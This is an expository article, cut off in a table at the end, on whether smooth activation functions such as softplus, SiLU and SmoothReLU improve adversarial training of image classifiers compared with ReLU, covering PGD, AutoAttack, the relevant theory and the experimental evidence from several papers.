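# Smooth activation functions and adversarial training

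## Adversarial training, ReLU and its smooth replacements

Adversarial training is used to make neural networks, mostly image classifiers, resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make the network misclassify them. Each training step searches for a harmful change to every image in the batch, then adjusts the network's weights so that the altered images get the right labels. The method is slow and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but it remains one of the most effective defences known.

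The dispute is about the activation function, a function of a single variable that the network applies to the output of every unit. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph therefore has a corner at zero. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) replaced ReLU with curves that have no corner and reported much better robustness without losing accuracy or adding computation. Others argue that the improvement comes from low activation curvature (a small maximum of the second derivative), or that it shrinks when the training settings are properly tuned. The question is still open. In March 2026, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, by Yu, Su and Zhu, reported measurements of how the function's shape near zero affects the result.

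The activation function is a small part of a large image classifier, but it can matter because the classifier applies it millions of times per image. Adversarial training also uses the function's derivative for two purposes, while ordinary training uses it for one.

### One iteration of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimization with a maximization inside it:

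$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image with correct label $y$ from the data distribution $D$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ must lie in the set $S$, which usually means that no pixel may change by more than a perturbation limit ε. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that the altered image must still be valid, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The inner step searches for the worst $\delta$, and the outer step then updates the weights.

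Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates the solution, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). One iteration runs as follows.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation, with each pixel's change uniform between −ε and ε, and add it to the image.
2. Run the network on the result, compute the loss, and work backwards to its gradient with respect to the pixels. Keep only the sign of each entry and move each pixel by a fixed step size $\eta$ in that direction.
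3. Project: pull any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as the budget allows.
4. Run the network on the final perturbed image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little way against it.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $\gamma$ for the learning rate, steps 2 and 3 and then step 4 are

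$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Suppose ε is 8 and $\eta$ is 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A pixel that starts 7 above its original value and has a positive gradient moves to 9 above, and the projection brings it back to 8.

PGD uses the sign of the gradient because, if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign would increase the loss the most within the limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes this move once, from the unaltered image, by computing $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$. The real loss is not linear, so FGSM becomes less accurate the more the gradient changes between the starting point and the edge of the allowed region. PGD instead recomputes the gradient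 at each step. PGD-k denotes the attack with k steps, and PGD-1 in this literature means FGSM with a random start.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, so more steps take more computation. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps, while Xie and colleagues used one (PGD-1), which they estimated takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) found that on one common set-up, multi-step PGD training took 6,954 seconds and single-step training with a random start took 1,902 seconds.

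The outer step also needs justification, because the perturbation was the worst one for the old weights and the update changes them. Danskin's theorem shows that a small enough step against the gradient at the perturbed input lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights and $\delta$ is a true maximizer. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that ReLU networks break the differentiability condition, but argued that the corners form a set of measure zero, so training will practically never land on one. They also observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. Their response addresses whether the gradient exists, but gives little information about how quickly it changes from one point to the next.

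### How the activation's derivative enters both gradients

A layer of the network multiplies the output $h_{\ell-1}$ of the previous layer by a weight matrix, adds a bias, and applies the activation function $\sigma$ to each entry:

$$z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \sigma(z_\ell), \qquad h_0 = x+\delta.$$

The chain rule carries the gradient back from the loss. At each activation the incoming signal gets multiplied, entry by entry, by the activation's derivative, a step that *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) writes out for ReLU, SiLU and GELU:

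$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_\ell} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_\ell}\odot \sigma'(z_\ell).$$

From there the signal goes two ways:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_\ell} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_\ell}\,h_{\ell-1}^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\ell-1}} = W_\ell^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_\ell}.$$

The left-hand expression is the weight gradient for the outer step. Applying the right-hand expression layer by layer down to $h_0$ gives the pixel gradient for the inner step. The pixel gradient therefore contains a factor $\sigma'$ from every layer, and the gradient for the weights of layer $\ell$ contains one from that layer and every layer above it.

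When a ReLU unit's input $z$ is −0.01, its derivative is 0 and the unit contributes nothing to the gradient with respect to the input or the weights. If a perturbation moves $z$ to +0.01, the derivative becomes 1 and the unit contributes in full. With SiLU, one of the smooth replacements, the same perturbation changes the derivative only from 0.495 to 0.505. Switching one ReLU unit has little effect, but a perturbation touches every pixel and may switch many units together. The gradient at the starting point then poorly predicts the loss a few steps away.

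### The functions and their derivatives

The table lists the functions that recur in this debate. $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution, and $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid.

| Activation | Formula | First derivative |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | 0 for $x<0$; 1 for $x>0$ |
| LeakyReLU | $x$ for $x\ge 0$; $ax$ for $x<0$, with small $a$ | $a$ for $x<0$; 1 for $x>0$ |
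| Softplus | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{\alpha x})$ | $s(\alpha x)$ |
| SiLU (Swish) | $x\,s(x)$ | $s(x) + x\,s(x)(1-s(x))$ |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | $\Phi(x) + x\,\varphi(x)$ |
| ELU | $x$ for $x\ge 0$; $c(e^x-1)$ for $x<0$ | $c\,e^x$ for $x<0$; 1 for $x>0$ |

In softplus, $\alpha$ sets the sharpness, and larger values bring the curve closer to ReLU. Swish can also be parameterized, as $x\,s(\beta x)$, which equals SiLU at $\beta=1$ and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, introduced GELU, which weights inputs by their magnitude, whereas ReLU gates them by their sign. GELU is similar to Swish, and *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, approximates it as $x\,s(1.702x)$.

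The differences between the derivatives lie mostly near zero. These are their values there, with $a=0.01$ for LeakyReLU and $c=1$ for ELU.

| First derivative at | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| LeakyReLU | 0.01 | 0.01 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus, α = 1 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Softplus, α = 10 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
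| SiLU | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| GELU | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| ELU | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Xie and colleagues call an activation smooth if its first derivative is continuous everywhere, and most later work follows this definition. (Mathematicians often require derivatives of every order.) Softplus, SiLU and GELU are smooth in this sense, but ReLU is not. Neither is LeakyReLU, whose derivative does not vanish for negative inputs but still jumps at zero. ELU is smooth at $c=1$ but not at any other positive value, because its slopes on the two sides of zero then differ. Even at $c=1$, its second derivative drops from 1 to 0 at the origin, so it is not twice differentiable there, although Yu and colleagues list it among the twice-differentiable functions.

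Continuity alone is a weak requirement. A softplus with $\alpha=1000$ is smooth by this definition, yet its derivative rises from 0.00005 to 0.99995 between −0.01 and +0.01, which for any practical gradient step is the same as ReLU's jump. Any claim that smoothness affects training therefore also needs to specify the scale over which the derivative changes.

Replacing ReLU changes the network's outputs as well as its gradients. For negative inputs, ReLU returns exactly zero, whereas SiLU dips to about −0.28, ELU falls towards −1, and softplus stays positive. If swapping ReLU for SiLU produces a gain, this shows that SiLU works better in that set-up, but further experiments are needed to show that the gain comes from removing ReLU's corner at zero.

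### Measuring robustness

Nearly all the evidence comes from two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as aeroplane and frog; 10,000 of them form the test set. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks typically process at 224 pixels square. The usual limit on the perturbation of each pixel is 8/255 of the full brightness range on CIFAR-10 (about 3%) and 4/255 on ImageNet (about 1.6%).

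Researchers report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard, whose most recent entries date from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the standard perturbation limit has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, and its ImageNet counterpart has 78.80% and 62.12%. On average, the leaderboard's models have clean accuracy 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

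Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. An attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture trained with FGSM scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD-7.

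Even PGD with many steps can overstate robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two causes. One is the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others. The other is the cross-entropy loss that PGD usually maximizes. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant can therefore make PGD fail without changing any of the network's decisions. An activation function that happened to produce larger output scores could likewise look more robust under PGD than it is.

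Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with settings that stay the same for every network:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by another difference of scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
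- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

The three gradient-based attacks use 100 iterations per run, and Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published papers with the ensemble. Robust accuracy was lower than the original figure for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, it fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

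The gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack varies between networks, so one figure cannot be converted into the other. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, a single-step training method named SSAT beat standard PGD training by 51.46% to 46.31% under PGD-50, but lost to it by 38.33% to 44.33% under AutoAttack. The SSAT network's accuracy dropped 13 points between the two attacks, while the PGD-trained network's dropped only two. A PGD figure from one paper therefore cannot be compared with an AutoAttack figure from another, and a ranking of activations under PGD is provisional until someone repeats the comparison with AutoAttack.

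### Training settings and fair comparisons

Three ordinary training settings recur in this debate. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every update to limit overfitting. Batch normalization rescales a layer's inputs to a standard mean and spread, using statistics from the current batch during training and stored averages at test time. Because it often comes just before the activation, it keeps many of the activation's inputs close to zero, where the functions above differ most. In adversarial training, the experimenter must also choose which of these two sets of statistics to use while searching for perturbations. Early stopping means keeping the version of the network that had the highest robust accuracy on held-out images during training, because that accuracy can decline later (robust overfitting).

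These choices have varied a lot between papers. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tabulated 21 published methods for CIFAR-10 and found three different weight decays, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and training runs from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the data). In the paper's own experiments, changing the weight decay within the published range moved robust accuracy by up to about seven points, more than the gain from many proposed improvements.

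The obvious protection is a matched recipe, in which the experimenter fixes one set of training settings and varies only the item under study. Pan and Yao built their benchmark of training methods this way, using the same architecture, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and data for every entry, so that a difference in the results would reflect the training method. For activations, a matched recipe shows the practical effect of changing the function and leaving everything else alone.

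A strictly matched comparison does not show what each function can achieve, because settings that suit one may be wrong for another. When Pang and colleagues compared activations on a small network, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ worked well for ReLU but gave much worse results for ELU. With a tenth of that weight decay, ELU reached 52.08% accuracy under PGD-10, 1.5 points below ReLU's 53.58%.

A separately tuned recipe optimizes the settings for each activation before comparing the best results. This requires many more training runs, and it is fair only if every function gets the same search effort and the experimenter picks the settings using held-out images that are not part of the final test. In their comparison, Pang and colleagues lowered the weight decay for ELU and three other functions but otherwise kept a baseline built around ReLU, so the settings were only partly adapted to each activation.

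## The case that ReLU's abrupt gradient weakens adversarial training

Xie and colleagues argue that the abrupt change in ReLU's gradient at zero harms both steps of adversarial training. The inner step follows a gradient that can change abruptly, so it finds weaker perturbations than the size limit allows. The outer step then updates the weights using a gradient with the same defect. Their evidence is experimental, but theoretical arguments for smooth networks appeared about three years earlier.

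### What smoothness guarantees for the inner step

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, wanted a form of adversarial training with provable guarantees. They replaced the hard limit on the perturbation with a charge for distance. For an original input $z_0$, the inner problem becomes

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z}\,\{\,\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\,\}$$

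where $\ell$ is the loss, $c$ is a cost that grows with the distance between $z$ and $z_0$, and $\gamma$ is the price per unit of cost. A high price keeps the perturbation small.

If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the loss curves upward at a rate of at most $K$ in any direction. If the cost curves upward at a rate of at least 1, subtracting $\gamma$ times the cost from the loss reduces that curvature by at least $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ exceeds $K$, the resulting expression curves downward everywhere (it is strongly concave), so it has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

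This argument fails for ReLU however large $\gamma$ is, because the slope jumps upward at the corner. For example, with the one-dimensional loss $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, a starting point $z_0=-0.1$ and $\gamma=4$, the penalized loss is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(z-z_0)^2$. It has a peak of height 0 at the starting point and a higher one, 0.025, at $z=0.15$. Gradient ascent starts on the lower peak, where the slope is zero, and stays there. If softplus with $\alpha=10$ replaces ReLU, the second derivative of the loss is at most 2.5, which is less than $\gamma$, so there is only one peak. The slope at the start is 0.27, and ascent moves to about $z=0.06$.

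Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. For a smooth loss and a large enough $\gamma$, they proved that training converges to a stationary point at the usual rate for non-convex problems, and that solving the inner problem slightly inaccurately adds only a fixed error. They therefore recommended ELU or sigmoid activations. In a toy experiment, they trained tiny networks to classify points in the plane by their distance from the origin. The ELU network learned a boundary symmetric around the origin, as it should be, while the ReLU network's boundary was lopsided.

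The guarantee covers only small to moderate perturbations. With the penalty on perturbations that Sinha and colleagues used for an ELU network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. At lower penalties, which allow larger perturbations, their method became a heuristic like the other methods and did worse than those methods against strong attacks. A softplus with $\alpha=1000$ gives a finite $K$, but it is so large that the guarantee covers only minute perturbations.

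A loss can also be smooth without a smooth activation. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) keeps ReLU and adds random noise to the input. The loss averaged over the noise is smooth, and the bound on how fast its gradient can change shrinks as the noise variance grows.

### Danskin's theorem and the outer step

The outer step tries to lower the worst-case loss, $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. When its smoothness condition holds, Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which $\phi$ changes as the weights move in a direction $v$:

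$$\phi'(\theta; v)=\max_{\delta\in M(\theta)}\; v\cdot g(\delta)$$

Here $g(\delta)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbation $\delta$, and $M(\theta)$ is the set of perturbations that maximize the loss. If there is only one such perturbation, the gradient of $\phi$ is $g(\delta)$ for that perturbation.

Mądry and colleagues drew a broader corollary, that a small step against the weight gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) disproved it with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. The corollary can fail when perturbations tie for worst. Suppose two tied perturbations have weight gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. A step along $(-1,-2)$, against the first gradient, lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3. The worst-case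 loss therefore rises, however small the learning rate. A small step along $(-1,0)$ would lower both losses.

Making the inner problem strongly concave ensures that it has only one maximizer, whereas making the loss smooth in the weights does not prevent ties. Sinha and colleagues showed that under their conditions the gradient of the worst-case loss always exists, and that the maximizer moves at most in proportion to the change in the weights. This is the best theoretical reason to expect smoothness to help the outer step. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that networks with ReLU need a more general version of Danskin's theorem. A wrong solution to the inner problem can then yield a direction of zero, which stops training.

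Practice does not follow the theory closely. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, yet the training still works well. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction for the weight update. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training early on in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization. But PGD training of networks with ReLU and batch normalization still performed better, which Latorre and colleagues acknowledge current theory cannot explain. The theory therefore gives a reason to try smooth activations but little basis for predicting how much they should help.

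### A hidden unit at −0.1

The argument of Xie and colleagues is about steps of finite size. A small example shows how ReLU's gradient, though correct at the starting point, can send a one-step attack the wrong way. Let a single pixel change by $\delta$, and let the loss be the sum of two hidden units:

$$L(\delta)=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-0.2\,\delta)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1+\delta)$$

At $\delta=0$, the first unit is on, with an input of 0.5, and the second is off, with an input of −0.1. The gradient of −0.2 therefore comes entirely from the first unit. If the perturbation limit is 0.5, FGSM moves the pixel to $\delta=-0.5$, which raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.6. Moving the pixel the other way would have switched the second unit on and raised the loss to 0.8.

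If we keep the same loss but compute its gradient with the derivative of softplus at $\alpha=10$, the second unit's derivative becomes 0.27 instead of 0, and the gradient becomes $-0.2\times0.99+0.27=+0.07$. FGSM then moves to $\delta=+0.5$ and finds the stronger perturbation.

The derivative of softplus at $z$ equals the probability that $z$ is positive after adding random noise from a logistic distribution with scale $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=10$ this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18 and would switch on a unit at −0.1 about 27% of the time, which is why the derivative there is 0.27. The softplus derivative is thus an average of ReLU's derivative over nearby inputs, so it carries information about how the unit behaves a short distance away.

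That information helps only if the attack goes far enough. In the example, the softplus derivative gives the better direction only once the limit exceeds about 0.17. If the limit were 0.1, the second unit could not switch on, and the attack would reach a loss of 0.52 with ReLU's gradient but only 0.48 with the softplus derivative.

A related problem, known as dying ReLU, affects the outer step. If a unit is off for every image, its incoming weights get no update, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it. With the softplus derivative, those weights still get an update.

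### Changing the gradient and keeping the network

To study the gradients alone, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the derivative of softplus in the backward pass, a technique known as straight-through estimation. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), which presents software for such substitutions, warns that replacing the function itself may have unwanted effects on the forward pass.

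Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet with PGD-1 at a limit of 4/255 and tested it under PGD-200. They could make the substitution in the inner step, the outer step, or both, because each step runs its own backward pass.

| Steps using the softplus derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-200) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Inner step (attack) | 68.3% | 34.5% |
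| Outer step (weight update) | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The substitution in the outer step gained 2.8 points of robust accuracy, nearly twice the 1.5 points from the inner step. Both substitutions together gained 3.9 points, slightly less than the 4.3-point sum of the separate gains. Training on stronger attacks usually lowers clean accuracy, and here it did so by half a point, whereas the change to the weight update improved both clean and robust accuracy. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the differences in robustness, because a score near 33% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images has a standard error of about 0.2 points, although variation between training runs adds to that.

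Xie and colleagues also measured the effect on the attack directly. On a network with ordinary training, PGD-1 reduced accuracy to 12.9% with the softplus derivative and to 16.9% with ReLU's own. On an adversarially trained network the difference was much smaller, 48.0% against 48.7%. A likely reason is that adversarial training already makes the loss more nearly linear around each image, so a better gradient improves the attack less. This would also explain why the inner step contributed the smaller share.

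A cruder substitution for ReLU's gradient also helped mainly through the weight updates. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, studied a method that treats ReLU's derivative as 1 everywhere in the backward pass. They tried it in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, and five-step PGD. Using it for the weight updates improved robustness. Using it for the attack as well added only a little, and only in the later epochs.

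### Whether a false gradient can be better

ReLU's derivative is exact everywhere except at zero. Replacing it with the softplus derivative does not give the gradient of the ReLU network's loss. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* that such a substitute is generally not the gradient of any function. It therefore cannot describe more accurately how the loss responds to an infinitely small step. It can only be more useful for a particular purpose, and the inner and outer steps have different purposes.

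The usefulness of a direction is easy to check for the inner step, because a better direction leads to a perturbation with a higher true loss. By this standard, the softplus derivative was better in the PGD-1 comparison above, though only slightly on the adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues found much larger effects when they attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with a multi-step version of FGSM. With five steps, ignoring ReLU in the backward pass raised the attack's success rate on a ResNet-50 from 67% to 90%. With ten steps and a perturbation limit of 0.05, it rose from 86% to 99%. With 500 steps both versions always succeeded, so ignoring ReLU made the attack faster but did not raise its success rate once it had enough steps.

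They also proved a result that suggests why, using a two-layer ReLU network with random Gaussian weights and an attack meant to match the network's output at an ideal perturbed input $x^\star$. On average, the gradient computed by ignoring ReLU points straight at $x^\star$. The true gradient has an extra term, which depends on the angle between the current input and $x^\star$ and bends the path away from $x^\star$.

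These results do not show that smoothness is responsible. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) describes ProxyGrad, a method that also uses gradient ascent on the input, in this case to find inputs that strongly activate a chosen unit. ProxyGrad can use ReLU in the forward pass and LeakyReLU's derivative in the backward pass, which helped the search escape poor local optima. LeakyReLU's derivative still jumps at zero, but like the softplus derivative, it lets some gradient through inactive units. Part of the inner step's gain in the ImageNet experiment may come from this extra gradient rather than from smoothness.

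Yin and colleagues offer a criterion that can be used for the outer step. A substitute gradient is acceptable if, on average, it correlates positively with the true gradient of the population loss (the expected loss over all possible data), because a small step against it then still lowers that loss. They studied a small network whose activation outputs only 0 or 1, so the activation's true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Substituting ReLU's derivative met the criterion, but substituting a constant derivative of 1 did not. Near some local minima, the gradient computed with the constant did not vanish and could push the weights away. On CIFAR-10, poor substitutes made training leave good solutions and settle on worse ones.

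The softplus derivative is a milder substitute for ReLU's. At $\alpha=10$, the two differ by less than 0.01 for any input more than about 0.46 from zero. But the proofs of Yin and colleagues concern ordinary training of a different kind of network. The evidence that the softplus derivative gives better weight updates in adversarial training is that the ResNet-50 trained with it was more robust.

That gain could instead come from longer gradients, which act like a higher learning rate. Li and colleagues found that in ordinary training, the advantage of ignoring ReLU largely disappeared once they rescaled all gradients to the same length, though in the attack it remained. This objection applies less to the softplus derivative, because its values at $z$ and $-z$ always add up to 1, as ReLU's do. For a unit whose inputs are spread evenly around zero, the average derivative is therefore 0.5 in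 both cases. Still, training the ReLU baseline at several learning rates would be a more direct check.

In ordinary training, a substitute for ReLU's derivative can help in one set-up and do nothing, or do harm, in another. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) kept ReLU in the forward pass and tried several substitute derivatives. The best came from B-SiLU, a shifted variant of SiLU. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained without data augmentation reached 56.51% accuracy with this derivative, against 48.99% for the same network with B-SiLU in both passes. LeakyReLU's derivative brought no gain. B-SiLU's derivative gave little or no benefit in two more modern networks. Conv2NeXt scored 83.87% with it, against 83.85% with plain ReLU, and a Swin Transformer fell from 61.25% to 57.15%.

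### More attack steps and longer training

Xie and colleagues tested the ReLU network with more familiar remedies for the weak attacks and poor optimization that its gradient may cause. To strengthen the attack, they trained with PGD-2, which recomputes the gradient halfway through and so can account for units that have switched on or off. Robustness rose a little, but clean accuracy fell, and each training iteration needed another forward and backward pass. To improve the optimization, they doubled the length of training, which raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

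Neither remedy worked as well as making the substitution in both steps, which raised robustness by 3.9 points without reducing clean accuracy or adding passes through the network. The failure of longer training is the more informative result, because more epochs should have recovered some of the lost robustness if a poor weight gradient merely slowed training down. But robust overfitting could also lower robustness during a longer run, so this result does not show that ReLU's gradient was at fault.

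### Replacing ReLU in both passes

Xie and colleagues then replaced ReLU with a smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, so the gradient again matched the function the network computed. They measured the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet under PGD-200.

| Activation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 33.0% |
| ReLU forward, softplus derivative backward | 36.9% |
| Softplus, α = 10 | 38.7% |
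| SmoothReLU | 40.3% |
| ELU, c = 1 | 41.1% |
| SiLU | 42.3% |

SiLU improved robustness by 9.3 points and clean accuracy by 0.9 points, to 69.7%. The paper also reports gains for larger networks and some exceptions on CIFAR-10.

In the two softplus rows, full replacement gained 5.7 points over ReLU, and using softplus only in the backward pass gained 3.9. Roughly two thirds of softplus's advantage can therefore come from the backward pass alone. The rest may arise because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the output of the unit that feeds it. When a ReLU unit's input is −0.1, its output is zero, so its outgoing weights get no update, whatever derivative the backward pass uses. A softplus unit with the same input outputs 0.03, so its outgoing weights can still be updated.

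There is no such breakdown for SiLU, which leads softplus by another 3.6 points. SiLU differs from ReLU over a much wider range of inputs than softplus at $\alpha=10$ does, and it gives negative outputs. Two further experiments were designed to separate the effect of smoothness from the effects of such differences.

### SmoothReLU and the response to negative inputs

Softplus, SiLU, GELU and ELU all respond to negative inputs, where ReLU returns zero, and that response might be the real source of the gain. Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU to exclude this possibility. It changes ReLU only on the positive side:

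$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+\alpha x) & x\ge 0\\ 0 & x<0\end{cases}\qquad f'(x)=\begin{cases}\frac{\alpha x}{1+\alpha x} & x\ge 0\\ 0 & x<0\end{cases}$$

The derivative rises continuously from 0 at $x=0$ towards 1, so the function is smooth in the sense used in this debate. The function approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. $\alpha$ starts at 400 and is trained along with the weights.

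SmoothReLU reached 40.3% robust accuracy, 7.3 points above ReLU, and its clean accuracy was 0.6 points higher. This is the strongest single result in favour of smoothness because both functions output zero for negative inputs, so a large gain doesn't require a response to those inputs.

SmoothReLU also undermines the example of the hidden unit at −0.1. Its derivative there is zero, just as ReLU's is, so it gives the attack no more information about that unit, and the unit's incoming weights still receive no update. Gradient passing through inactive units therefore did not produce the 7.3 points. The remaining explanation is the behaviour of units just above zero, where SmoothReLU's derivative rises gradually from zero while ReLU's jumps straight to one.

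How gradually the derivative rises depends on $\alpha$. At the initial value of 400, the derivative reaches 0.80 at $x=0.01$ and 0.98 at $x=0.1$, so for most inputs the function is hardly distinguishable from ReLU. The second derivative just above zero is 400, compared with a maximum of 2.5 for the softplus in the table. If $\alpha$ stayed near 400 throughout training, removing the jump helped even though a very steep rise replaced it. If training reduced $\alpha$ to about 10, the derivative would be only 0.5 at $x=0.1$, which would suggest that the gradual rise caused the gain. The adjustable parameter also gives the network some freedom that ReLU lacks.

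### ELU, CELU and the size of the corner

The other control starts from a smooth function and adds a corner. ELU is smooth at $c=1$, and at other values its derivative jumps by $|c-1|$ at zero. When Xie and colleagues increased $c$ from 1 to 2, robust accuracy fell at each step, from 41.1% to about 33%. At $c=2$, where the jump is as large as ReLU's, robustness was also about the same as ReLU's.

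They repeated the test with CELU, a version of ELU that removes the corner by stretching the exponential:

$$\mathrm{CELU}(x)=c\,(e^{x/c}-1)\ \text{ for } x<0,\qquad \mathrm{CELU}'(x)=e^{x/c}\ \text{ for } x<0$$

CELU's derivative is 1 at zero for every $c$, and its robustness depended far less on $c$. Both functions level off at $-c$ for very negative inputs, so the lower floor cannot explain why ELU became less robust.

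Other properties change along with the corner. Just below zero, ELU's derivative at $c=2$ is 2, and it stays above 1 for all inputs between −0.69 and 0. Gradients can grow as they pass through many layers of such units, which might disturb training even without a jump in the derivative. CELU's derivative never exceeds 1. As $c$ rises, ELU's negative side becomes more curved, while CELU becomes less curved, with a maximum second derivative of $1/c$. The decline from 41.1% to 33% could therefore be due to the corner, the steeper slope or the higher curvature.

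Comparing softplus functions with different values of $\alpha$ avoids most of these complications. They are all smooth, with a derivative that rises from 0 to 1, and differ only in how sharply it rises. They should all do well if a continuous gradient is what matters, but if robustness falls as $\alpha$ grows, the amount of curvature must matter too.

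## The case that low curvature matters and smoothness does not

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, made this kind of comparison using the parametric form of Swish. They concluded that activations with low curvature reduce overfitting in adversarial training, whether or not they are smooth. They also found a smooth function that did worse than ReLU. They trained with ten attack steps, while Xie and colleagues used one. With more attack steps, a better gradient improves the inner step less.

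### Activation curvature

Singla and colleagues define the curvature of a smooth activation as the largest value of its second derivative, $\max_x \sigma''(x)$. This is the fastest rate at which the slope rises. (In geometry, curvature also depends on the slope itself.) The smooth functions they tested all have the form $\sigma(x)=x\,g(x)$, so

$$\sigma''(x)=2g'(x)+x\,g''(x),$$

and at zero only $2g'(0)$ remains. For three of the functions the peak lies exactly there.

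| Activation | $g(x)$ | $g'(0)$ | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
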